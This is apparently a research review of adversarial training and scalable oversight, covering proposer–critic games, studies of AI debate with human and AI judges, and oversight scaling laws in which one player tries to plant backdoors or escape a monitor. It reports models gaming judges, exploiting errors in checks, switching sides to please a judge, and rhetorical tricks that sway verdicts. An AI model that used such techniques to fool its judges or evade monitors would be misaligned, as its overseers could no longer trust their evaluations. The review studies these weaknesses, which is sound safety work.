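$$\max_{\text{proposer}}\ \min_{\text{critic}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,c)\right]$$

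The two objectives agree only if the critic finds a failed requirement whenever there is one. For example, a biography with 30 claims, three of them false, should earn 0. A critic that picks a claim at random hits a false one 10% of the time, so the biography earns 0.9 on average. The reward gets closer to the true value as the critic gets better at finding false claims.

One of the published examples is a biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud. The game goes as follows:

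1. The proposer writes eight sentences. In the sixth, it calls Wadud the first woman to lead a Friday prayer in a major American mosque.
2. The critic names one sentence and the false claim in it. Before training, it disputed the opening sentence, denying that Wadud was a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, it disputed the sixth, because the prayer took place in a church hall in New York.
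3. The validator, which is the outside check, first confirms that the claim really appears in that sentence. This stops the critic from inventing a false claim and attributing it to the proposer. The validator then checks the claim against Wikipedia.
4. If the claim is false, the critic gets 1 and the proposer gets 0. If it is true, the rewards are reversed.
5. Training makes the proposer more likely to write biographies that survive the check, and the critic more likely to raise objections that the validator upholds.

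Wu and colleagues trained on biographies of 120 people, with ten biographies per person and four objections to each biography, so each round takes 4,800 checks. An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 separate facts, so checking every fact would take about 36,000. The table shows the results for 50 other people, with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as proposer. FactScore is the share of stated facts that Wikipedia supports.

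| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | FactScore | Checks used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | None |
| Reward model, no outside check | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | None |
| Every fact checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC scored slightly higher than exhaustive checking while using 5.7 times fewer checks, although its biographies contained slightly fewer correct facts. It also scored higher with a smaller Qwen model, averaging 0.831 over three runs against 0.793 for exhaustive checking. On medical topics, it scored 0.955 against 0.945.

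For programming, the critic proposes an input on which it expects the program to fail. The validator runs the program and a reference solution on that input and compares the outputs. In one example, a program was supposed to enlarge a drawing and fill the new area with empty pixels, but returned a blank canvas. The untrained critic suggested an empty drawing, for which a blank canvas is the correct output. The trained critic suggested a filled two-by-two drawing enlarged to three by three, which exposes the bug.

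RLAC raised one Qwen model's average score across several programming benchmarks from 50.8 to 53.2 and another's from 55.1 to 56.6. Training on a fixed set of tests for each problem raised the scores slightly less, to 52.3 and 55.9, even though it used eleven times as many problems and about 40 times as many test runs.

### Telling good criticism from bad

The Critic-Discernment Game trains the proposer to judge criticism of its own work. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the proposer solves a math problem and then reads a critique, which comes from a helpful critic that points out the error if the answer is wrong, or from a misleading critic that makes one up if the answer is right. The proposer doesn't know which critic it faces and must decide whether to change its answer. The answer key determines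 which critic responds and who wins, and the game trains all three roles.

Training raised the share of MATH500 problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved from 49.4% to 51.7%, and its score for recognising whether a step in a solution was right from 55.4% to 67.5%. Training with only one of the two critics made the model worse at correcting itself than it had been before, probably because it learned either to trust every critique or to ignore them all. A critic that always attacks, like the one in the MATS run, creates the same incentive to trust or ignore every critique.

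The critiques in this game come after a complete solution. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026), one model instead corrupts a passage in the middle of its own reasoning and then tries to reach the right answer anyway. An answer key again decides the outcome.

### What the opponent adds

Several of these studies include a version with the outside check but without a trained critic, so readers can compare what the check and the trained critic each contribute.

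| Measure | Before training | Check without a trained critic | Check with a trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore, 8B model | 0.653 | 0.867 (every fact checked) | 0.889 |
| FactScore, 4B model | 0.619 | 0.825 (fixed critic) | 0.817 |
| HumanEval, a programming benchmark | 91.5% | 92.1% (fixed critic) | 93.3% |
| Average of seven reasoning measures, Llama 8B | 42.5 | 43.4 (rewards for right answers only) | 45.5 |

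For the biographies, most of the improvement comes from the check. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, FactScore fell to 0.607, slightly below the untrained model's score, so in that experiment the adversary did not help without a reliable check.

The trained critic's contribution there is easy to miss from FactScore alone. Against a fixed critic, the proposer reached a high FactScore partly by writing less. Its biographies averaged 17.8 correct facts, compared with 19.6 before training and 21.6 against the trained critic. It had also learned to avoid the kinds of error the fixed critic looked for. Late in training, the validator upheld about 19% of the fixed critic's objections and about 40% of the trained critic's.

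The same thing happened with code, where the share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's stayed above 39%. This supports Kenton and colleagues' view that a critic has to train alongside the proposer, but the effect on the final programs was small. The HumanEval scores, 92.1% and 93.3%, differ by two of the 164 problems.

The adversary seems to matter more in the Critic-Discernment Game, where training with the answer key alone produced less than a third of the game's average gain. But several of the measures in that average test how well a model spots and corrects mistakes, which the game trains. On plain problem-solving, rewarding right answers worked about as well as the game.

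In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, the verifier also improved without a sneaky role. The researchers trained a single proposer only to win the verifier's approval, until fewer than 20% of its answers were right. They then labelled its solutions with the answer key, trained a new verifier on them and started again. In later rounds the proposer generally took longer to find a weakness. Much of the verifier's robustness can therefore come from fresh labels on the current proposer's solutions. But the verifiers didn't consistently get better at resisting the other kinds of attack, and there was no clear sign that the solutions became easier for people to check.

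The adversary also needs a check. When Chen and colleagues trained their error-planting proposer without penalising it for altered steps that failed to mislead the solver, the share of its steps that did mislead the solver fell from 21.5% before any self-play to 12.1%. With the penalty, the share eventually rose to 33.6%.

### When the check is wrong

Wu and colleagues' random verdicts are an extreme case. Real checks are usually right, but their errors can follow a pattern. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) show in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* that the source of the check matters a great deal. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model to misread "at most n" as "less than n". The model then wrote counting tasks and programs to solve them, and trained on the answers it gave that matched the programs' output.

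The computer always executed the code correctly, but the model had written its misreading into the programs, so running them was not an objective check. After three rounds, the model answered test questions on this point correctly at most 3% of the time. When the original model, which had never learned the misreading, wrote the programs instead, the figure rose to between 23% and 58%.

Even a correct answer key can fail to correct a mistake that the model makes almost every time. Chauhan and colleagues had also taught the model to count list positions from zero, and it did so in almost every attempt. Their procedure, like many others, trains the model only on tasks it solves in some attempts but not others, so almost none of the tasks that could have corrected the mistake entered training. In one run, the error barely changed over six rounds.

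Fixing the first misreading also created a new error. A model with the original misreading correctly answers two when asked how many of the numbers 2, 5 and 7 are at most 6. After the correction, the model increasingly counted the 7 too. It had learned to include one more number than before, which is right only when the limit itself is in the list. A test of only the cases the model used to get wrong would not have revealed the new error.

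The programming version of RLAC has a similar weakness, because its reference solutions come from a language model. If the reference for the drawing task also returned a blank canvas, the two outputs would match and the proposer would be rewarded for its bug. Wu and colleagues checked for this problem by using references from GPT-4o instead of a Qwen model, and the average score was almost the same (56.5 against 56.6). That is reassuring, but both sets of references had to pass the same tests, and some of those tests were faulty.

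A critic can also seek out rare errors in a check, just as debaters can steer towards questions a judge tends to get wrong. If the reference solution fails only on empty lists, a critic that has learned to test programs with empty lists would beat even a correct program every time, and training would push the proposer to copy the reference's bug.

Errors in a check are also hard to notice if researchers use the same check for the final evaluation. The biography experiments used FactScore both as the validator and as the measure of success, so a proposer that learned to exploit its mistakes would also have scored well in the final evaluation. The programming benchmarks had their own tests, so the smaller gains there are more trustworthy.

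### Tasks without a check

The outside check is needed only during training, so the verifier or critic can later judge answers that nobody has labelled. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier trained on many subjects with known answers might also work on subjects without them, but they trained on a single dataset and didn't test this. The Self-Play Critic's results on DeltaBench suggest that this kind of transfer can't be assumed. DeltaBench also covers mathematics, but its reasoning differs in length and style, which was enough to make the trained critic miss more errors than the untrained one.

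*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) applies the idea to writing tasks that have no checker. A critique earns a reward only if it identifies a real weakness, the writer acts on it, and the revision improves on that point. This is a sensible definition of useful feedback, but without an outside check, a judge has to decide whether the weakness was real and whether the revision is better. That brings back the risks that Kenton and colleagues and the MATS team encountered.

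Many tasks can be only partly checked by a program. For a research plan, a program can confirm that the cited papers exist and that the sample size follows from the stated assumptions, but it can't determine whether the question is worth asking. A critic trained with such a check would get better at finding bad citations and faulty arithmetic, but the training wouldn't reward it for objecting to a pointless experiment.

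## Outputs from stronger models and tasks without answer keys

Stronger models and new kinds of question can make a judge's measured error rates out of date even if nobody trains a model against the judge.

### Judging answers from newer models

Singh and colleagues measured how much this hurts judges that work alone. They fine-tuned three open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B) to pick the better of two answers to a question. One answer was right and the other wrong, and both came from the same model, so the judge couldn't rely on differences in style between models. A judge scored a point only if it chose correctly when shown the pair in each order, so random guessing would score 25%.

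The researchers trained each judge on answers from either an older group of models or a newer, stronger group. They used three training methods: imitating GPT-4o's correct verdicts, learning to prefer GPT-4o's correct verdicts to its incorrect ones (DPO), and a combination of the two. They then tested every judge on both groups' answers, using new questions as well as fresh answers to the training questions.

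The table shows the scores for Mistral-24B with the combined method, which did best on most of the tests.

| Judge trained on answers from | Older models, training questions | Older models, new questions | Newer models, training questions | Newer models, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models | 76.9% | 71.4% | 71.9% | 65.2% |
| Newer models | 75.7% | 68.5% | 81.3% | 71.1% |

In the mathematics experiments, judges trained on older answers scored lower on new questions when the answers came from newer models. The loss ranged from 0.9 to 6.2 points across nine combinations of judge and training method. Retraining on newer answers raised scores on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points, with the smallest gains from imitation alone. The judge that had lost 6.2 points gained 5.9 from retraining but scored 2.9 points lower on older answers. For the other retrained judges, the change on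 older answers ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1.

New questions lowered this judge's score about as much as new answers did, or more. The drop was 5.5 points when the judge had trained on older answers and 10.2 points when it had trained on newer ones. The judge may have learned the solutions to some training questions as well as how to judge. If a developer tested the judge trained on older answers on its training questions, and then used it on a newer model's answers to new questions, they would overestimate its score by almost 12 points.

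Training on old answers explains only part of the loss. Before any fine-tuning, the three judges scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the newer models' answers, so those models' mistakes seem to have been harder for them to spot. Training can overcome this difficulty, since eight of the nine judges trained on newer answers scored higher on those than on older ones. The loss also depends on the subject. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many fields, judges lost only 0.1 to 1.8 points on newer answers.

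Singh and colleagues also tried a fix that needs less training, giving old judges one extra round on newer answers. They describe this as a more balanced way to adapt, but it raised the three judges' scores on newer answers by only 3.3, 0 and 0.7 points, whereas training a judge from scratch on newer answers raised them by 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4. For Ministral and Mistral, the gap between older and newer answers narrowed mainly because the judges got worse on the older ones.

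None of these judges read a critique, so the study measures the problem but doesn't test whether a critic would reduce it. Retraining isn't a remedy for tasks without an answer key, because the new training pairs need correct labels. The measured losses may also be too low for the hardest questions, because the researchers kept a question for a given model only if that model gave both right and wrong answers in 20 attempts. This excluded the questions it always got wrong.

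### How success falls as the gap grows

The generators in that study fell into two groups. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, instead tried to describe how oversight changes over a whole range of abilities. They treat it as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to get past the Guard. Every model plays both roles against the others and receives an Elo rating for each. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

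$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H-G)/400}}$$

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower has a 9% chance. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until its general ability reached some level, then rise with general ability, and level off once the model played perfectly. They saw this pattern in a counting game that has a known winning strategy, then tested 13 or 14 models on four games that more closely resemble oversight.

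| Game | Guard's task | What happens as models get more capable | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group through discussion | Both roles improve, the Guard faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | The judge improves, the debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | The Houdini improves much faster | 10.0% |
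| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | The Guard improves, the Houdini stays level | 9.4% |

At a gap of 400 points, the estimate for debate is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. Debate seems far ahead of the other games, but a random Guard almost never wins those, so the estimates can't be compared directly. More encouragingly, the judges' ratings rose while the debaters' stayed level, presumably because a more capable model argues better for both the right answer and the wrong one. The judges improved on three of the four sets of 20 questions.

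These percentages are rough, because the weakest and strongest models were only 274 points apart and the figures for a 400-point gap come from extending the fitted lines. The researchers prompted the players but did not train them. The debate ratings also don't compare each judge with the same judge working alone, so the study can't show how much the opponent contributed. The steep curve for Backdoor Code mostly reflects programming skill, since more capable models more often planted a flaw that worked, but their working flaws were no more likely to escape detection.

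In this model, only the difference between the two ratings matters. In Wang's training runs, however, the judge's quality predicted judge hacking better than its lead over the proposer did. A law fitted to prompted players may not hold for a proposer that trains for a long time against one judge.

### Overseeing in several steps

Engels and colleagues then ask whether developers can cross a large gap in stages. In this scheme, which works only if every stage succeeds, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and so on up to the target.

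Suppose the target is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability and 300 points above it in the game, and that both roles gain one game point for each point of general ability. A Houdini no more capable than its overseer would then be 200 points behind (300 - 500), so the game favours the overseer when the players are equally capable. With n equal stages, the Houdini's lead at each stage is -200 + 500/n, and the chance that all the stages succeed is

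$$\left(1 + 10^{(-200 + 500/n)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

| Stages | Houdini's lead at each stage | Chance of success at each stage | Chance that every stage succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 50 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | -33 | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 4 | -75 | 60.6% | 13.5% |

Smaller gaps make each stage easier, but each extra stage adds another chance to fail. Using two stages works best here, but it still fails more than 80% of the time.

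If equally capable players had even chances, one stage would succeed 5.3% of the time and two stages only 3.7%, so adding a stage would make things worse. If the target were 1,500 points more capable but still only 300 points ahead in the game, five stages would succeed 97% of the time. In that game, a target only as capable as its overseer would be 1,200 points behind. Nesting therefore amplifies an advantage the overseer already has but can't create one. For a proposer–critic game, it matters whether the critic gives the judge such an advantage. The calculation also treats the stages as independent, and Engels and colleagues warn that errors in real oversight could compound or partly cancel.

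### Debates about questions with no agreed answer

Singh's team and Engels's team could count mistakes because their tasks had definite outcomes. On a moral or political question, nobody can say whether a debate led the judge to the right verdict, but researchers can still test whether debaters argue better for what they believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), a year before their study of human and AI judges. One of the debate questions is whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction.

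Claude 3.5 Haiku judged debates between o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model's belief was defined as its most common answer when asked the same question five times. Of 300 questions, the study kept the 145 on which none of the four debating models changed its position when the question was reworded. In the debates with simultaneous speeches, each pair of models argued both sides of every question.

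All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own position. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the idea that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, where lying means arguing against one's own belief. But the same effect would also help a model win when it defends a mistaken belief.

The judge's leanings could also explain much of the result. On average, the judge picked the same side in about 85% of the debates on a given question, whoever was arguing. Suppose a debater shares the judge's preference on 80% of the questions and argues equally well whether or not it believes its side. It would still win about 71% of the debates in which it defends its own belief (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15). The researchers didn't measure the judge's beliefs. A better test would record the judge's answer to each question before the debate and include only the questions on which the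 debater and the judge disagree.

In another part of the study, models chose which side to defend after reading a description of a judge whose views clashed with their own. They often switched to the side the judge would favour, but they rarely abandoned their own position when they had no description. The proposer in a proposer–critic game always chooses its answer, so it could do the same if it knew the judge's leanings.

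When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings. Engels and colleagues' debaters also took turns, so a similar bias toward the second speaker may have lowered their judges' scores.

When GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it tended to prefer those that contradicted the writer's belief, rating them clearer, more relevant and better supported. Rewarding well-made arguments would therefore train a model for something different from rewarding debate wins, and without an answer key, a developer could not tell which reward led to better answers.

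### Research proposals

Judging research is a more practical example. AI companies want models to help choose which experiments to run, and Anthropic points out that on such tasks human judgement has to stand in for the truth, although people often disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between the two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while other researchers agreed with them an estimated 77% of the time. No other model was measurably better than chance.

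Newer models have not clearly improved on this. When Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is at least plus or minus ten points, so small differences between models could be noise. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives his impression that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. If he is right, a model can become more dangerous as a proposer without getting better at judging.

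Each of these models judged the proposals by itself. Readers of the post announcing *TASTE* suggested having several agents debate the proposals, and one calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each. A fair test of a critic would also need to compare it with simpler improvements. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. When they hid the question from the models, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

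### The experiment that is missing

Singh and colleagues' judges had no critic, and neither Engels and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues trained their debaters. A direct test would put a trained critic through the same changes in models and subjects:

1. Train a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a frozen judge, then freeze the critic too.
2. Have a newer and stronger model answer new mathematics problems, along with questions from another subject, such as law or biology. Keep the answer keys away from all the models.
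3. Ask the judge to rule on every answer three times: alone, with a critique from the untrained critic, and with one from the trained critic.
4. Use the answer keys to calculate the true-positive and false-positive rates for each condition.

The comparison also has to include answers from the older model, because a critic can raise a judge's accuracy without preventing it from falling on a stronger model's answers. The figures below are invented.

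| Who advises the judge | Accuracy on the older model's answers | Accuracy on the newer model's answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 71% | 65% | 6 points |
| Critic A | 77% | 71% | 6 points |
| Critic B | 73% | 72% | 1 point |

Critic A improves the verdicts on both models' answers, but a developer who measured the judge on the older answers would still overestimate it by six points. Critic B improves the verdicts less at first but prevents most of the drop on the newer answers, so the original measurement stays useful only with critic B.

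The critic may also be less accurate on the new answers. After training, the Self-Play Critic caught fewer wrong steps in unfamiliar long reasoning than it had before. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, critics helped only when they classified answers better than the judge did. The researchers should therefore also record how often the critic alone is right about the new answers.

For research proposals, experienced researchers' preferences would have to replace the answer key. That requires many more judgements than TASTE contains. Narrowing the margin of error to two percentage points takes about 2,400 independent pairs, though fewer would be enough if the judge assessed the same pairs with and without a critique. The labels are also noisy. The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before Baig and colleagues had them discuss their disagreements and kept only confident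 judgements.

Running the proposed experiments would give more reliable labels for part of the task. A judge could predict which of two methods will work better, with and without a critic, and the researchers could then test both methods. The results would show whether the critic improved the predictions, but people would still have to decide whether the experiment was worth running.

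## Human judges and panels

People's judgement is the standard for questions such as which research proposal is better, so a critic has to help people as well as AI judges. The first experiments were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 online workers had 90 seconds with a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words and chose between two answers to a question about it. Short quotations supporting each answer improved accuracy, but adding a written argument for each answer did not improve it further.

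Those arguments contained no rebuttals, so the next experiment added a round of counter-arguments. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave sixteen selected judges five minutes per decision. The judges chose the right answer 72.2% of the time with the arguments and 74.8% without them, a difference that chance could explain.

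Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result with more skilled debaters and judges who couldn't open the story at all. Most of the 19 participants came from New York University's debating team. The judges could question the debaters and decided when to stop, with a small score penalty for each extra round. They were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy in which the researchers assigned the consultant's side. In 46% of the judges' mistakes after debates, the honest debater overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence, which a stronger debater might have found. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy. A few months later, Khan and colleagues found that human judges did benefit from AI debaters, again on stories the judges couldn't read.

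### Help with finding flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested something closer to a proposer–critic game. They trained OpenAI models to criticise summaries of short texts and gave the critiques to people looking for flaws. In one example, a summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that it was set in a video game. With the critiques, people found about 50% more flaws. They also found 50% more of the flaws that human writers had planted in misleading summaries.

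A judge must accept good work as well as find flaws. The model had to write a critique even when the summary was perfect, and counting the flaws found doesn't measure how often such critiques would lead people to reject a good summary. Saunders and colleagues also saw no clear sign that, as models got larger, their critiques caught up with their ability to recognise flawed answers. The models may therefore have been able to detect flaws that their critiques left out.

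People may also simply trust the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 192 people answer difficult questions while talking to GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. Participants knew it was usually right. Half of them first read arguments that GPT-4 had written for both answers. Reading these arguments helped on the questions GPT-4 got wrong but gave no overall advantage.

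A person who always agrees with such a model scores 75%, which is hard to beat. If the arguments raised accuracy by nine points on the quarter of questions the model got wrong, a loss of three points on the rest would cancel the gain. In a second experiment, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after searching the web, even when the answers were wrong.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges with different existing beliefs about COVID-19, 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, to assess factual claims about the disease. A debate between two copies of GPT-4o raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a consultant, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

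Consultancy had little effect on overall accuracy because people tended to follow the consultant whether it was right or wrong, and it was right about half the time. Based on the published counts, accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the truth and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for a falsehood.

### Correcting a mistaken belief

Each of those 68 people judged several claims. Carro and colleagues avoided this in their 2026 study by having each person judge only one. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. On supersonic aircraft, for example, the experiment went as follows:

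1. The participant says whether people have built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. This sorts participants into those with a right or a wrong general belief, in roughly equal numbers.
2. The participant chooses between two accounts of the 1970s. In the true one, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market. In the false one, it funded research and concluded that such flight was not viable.
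3. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for the two accounts over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. One points out that the Concorde entered service in 1976, and the other replies that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.
4. The participant chooses again.

The study includes 507 people across five conditions, but its main result comes from 92 of them. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, or from 38 right answers to 53. The final score is not far above chance, since 92 people guessing between two options would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The group also started unusually low, while the other groups began at about 51%, so its accuracy would tend to rise even if everyone discarded their answer and guessed again.

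How people changed their answers is better evidence that they learned something. The table shows counts calculated from the published percentages. People in the last two rows discussed the question with others only after reading the debate and answering alone, so these groups provide two more tests of the same debates.

| What people read | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
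|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 41 of 80 | 39 of 80 | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Debate, main group | 38 of 92 | 53 of 92 | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Debate, before talking with other people | 66 of 127 | 80 of 127 | 21 of 61 (34%) | 7 of 66 (11%) |
| Debate, before talking with AI models | 53 of 105 | 57 of 105 | 18 of 52 (35%) | 14 of 53 (26%) |

The consultant changed right and wrong answers about equally often. Debate corrected about a third of the wrong answers in every group and led people to abandon fewer of their right ones. Accuracy across the three debate groups combined rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This ten-point gain is smaller than the main group's sixteen, but it comes from 324 people, and the final accuracy is clearly above chance.

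The consultant also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 in the main debate group.

People who began with the wrong general belief improved the most but still ended below 50% accuracy. In the main group, 9 of these 45 people were right before the debate and 20 were right afterwards.

To test whether the learning carried over, Carro and colleagues had 89 other people answer one question before the debate and a different one on the same topic after it, such as whether a supersonic accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, which is not a significant gain. They conclude that the benefit seems to transfer, because this group ended about as accurate as the main group. But the interval for the difference between the two groups runs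 from -15 to +13 points, so much of the benefit could have been lost.

### Votes and discussions among people

Carro and colleagues also tested whether juries can offset individual judges' errors. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their answers as votes, rather than recruiting separate juries. A majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Weighted voting was the most accurate method for people, but its lead over a simple majority was only two of the 72 groups.

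Simple voting should produce an improvement of about this size. If three people are each right 59% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 63% of the time. With 72 groups, however, the margin of error is about 11 points, so the result is weak evidence of how independent the errors were.

Discussion did not measurably improve people's accuracy. Small groups of people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% after the debate to 62.2% after the discussion, while their confidence rose. People who instead talked with two AI models, each arguing for one of the statements, went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a gain that could be due to chance.

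### The same debates with AI judges

Debate helped some AI judges and hurt others. The table shows results for models that had no instructions about what to believe. Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
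| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Carro and colleagues contrast people with weaker AI models by how much each group's accuracy changed. After the debate, all of these models except Gemma were still right far more often than people. Those models had probably learned many of the facts in training, which left them less room to improve.

The researchers created AI judges that started out wrong by instructing models to hold a false general belief. These judges' accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro but fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers told the judges to answer from their assigned perspective, but also to revise their views if the arguments were strong enough. They acknowledge that some judges may have been following the first instruction rather than weighing the evidence. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether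 a weak AI judge that truly lacks the facts would learn from a debate, as Khan and colleagues' judges did.

Increasing an AI panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy under any decision rule tested, which is unsurprising given how often AI judges make the same errors. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Discussion often made judges side with the majority. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges with the right answer abandoned it in 16.5% of cases, while those with the wrong answer corrected it in only 8.6%. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. This supports the advice to choose jurors with different biases. But the researchers also gave the mixed panels varied personas, so the benefit may not have come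 from the different models. They did not test voting in mixed panels.

### Rewriting one side of a debate

Carro and colleagues' debaters argued in the model's default style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, researchers at Brown University gave one side a rhetorical advantage. Each of 369 people read one of 68 debates about a detective story they hadn't seen. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect.

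The researchers used four stories, each with one ordinary debate and sixteen altered ones. In each altered debate, they rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttal and left the other side's unchanged. They used four techniques: adding length, adding technical jargon, returning repeatedly to facts from the opening speech, and committing a logical fallacy, such as treating one event as the cause of another because it came first. Half of the altered debates favoured the culprit's accuser, and half favoured the innocent suspect's accuser.

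When the researchers altered one speaker's case, verdicts moved towards that speaker by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The first speaker won over 66.9% of people when the first speaker's case was altered and 49.7% when the second speaker's was, and the estimate is half that gap. In the ordinary debates, 70.8% sided with the first speaker, so altering the first speaker's case didn't improve on the original. The visible benefit went to the second speaker, whose share rose from 29% to 50%. Only 72 people read the ordinary debates, so this imbalance may be chance.

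The shift is probably larger than typical rhetoric would produce, because the researchers selected the altered debates for their effect on AI judges. They tried each one on six models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant by itself, so the experiment doesn't show which techniques worked.

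The rewriting didn't make people less accurate on average, because the researchers had helped true and false accusations equally often. People were right in 51% of the ordinary debates and 52% of the altered ones. It's discouraging that they did no better than a coin toss even without manipulation. But the study had no group that judged the cases unaided, so it can't show whether debate helped or hurt accuracy.

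The researchers also report that people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the difference, because that side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. The two stories in which it spoke first may have been easier to solve.

Most people couldn't tell when a debater was using one of these techniques. They reported bias in 55% of the altered debates and 49% of the ordinary ones. The 30% who correctly named the altered side chose it less often than the others (48% compared with 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit. Neither familiarity with the technique nor experience judging debates protected people.

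On the detective stories, the most confident people were right less than half the time, so weighting votes by confidence would have been a poor method. Confidence was a better guide in Carro and colleagues' debates, where people who rated their confidence at 75 or more were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall.

### How the two results fit together

The two studies are compatible, because a debate can inform people and still leave them open to manipulation. Their results probably differ partly because they used different kinds of questions. A fact such as the Concorde's first year of service can settle a dispute for someone who didn't know it. In the detective stories, both sides drew on the same evidence, which supported two plausible readings, so presentation could matter more.

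The effects were also similar in size. Debate raised accuracy by about ten points in Carro and colleagues' three groups, and rhetoric moved verdicts by about nine points in the detective stories. If the two effects applied to the same questions and added up, a dishonest debater could cancel nearly all of debate's benefit by being the only one to use the rhetorical techniques. If both debaters used them, the effects of the techniques might cancel out, depending on whether they work as well for true claims as for false ones. The combined estimate of 8.6 points doesn't show whether they do.

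Neither study tested debaters trained at length to persuade people. Carro and colleagues prompted an existing model to defend assigned statements, and note that their results describe average debates, not the worst an adversary could find. The Brown researchers chose the debaters' techniques in advance and told them not to invent evidence. A trained debater could discover techniques that nobody had listed, as the MATS critic did.

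Training debaters takes far more verdicts than people can easily provide, so a model that imitates human judges, like Arnesen and colleagues' judge, would probably have to judge instead. Debaters trained this way may learn to exploit mistakes that only the model makes, as well as those it shares with people. To tell these two kinds of mistake apart, researchers would need to have people judge debates from late in training and then compare their verdicts with the model's.
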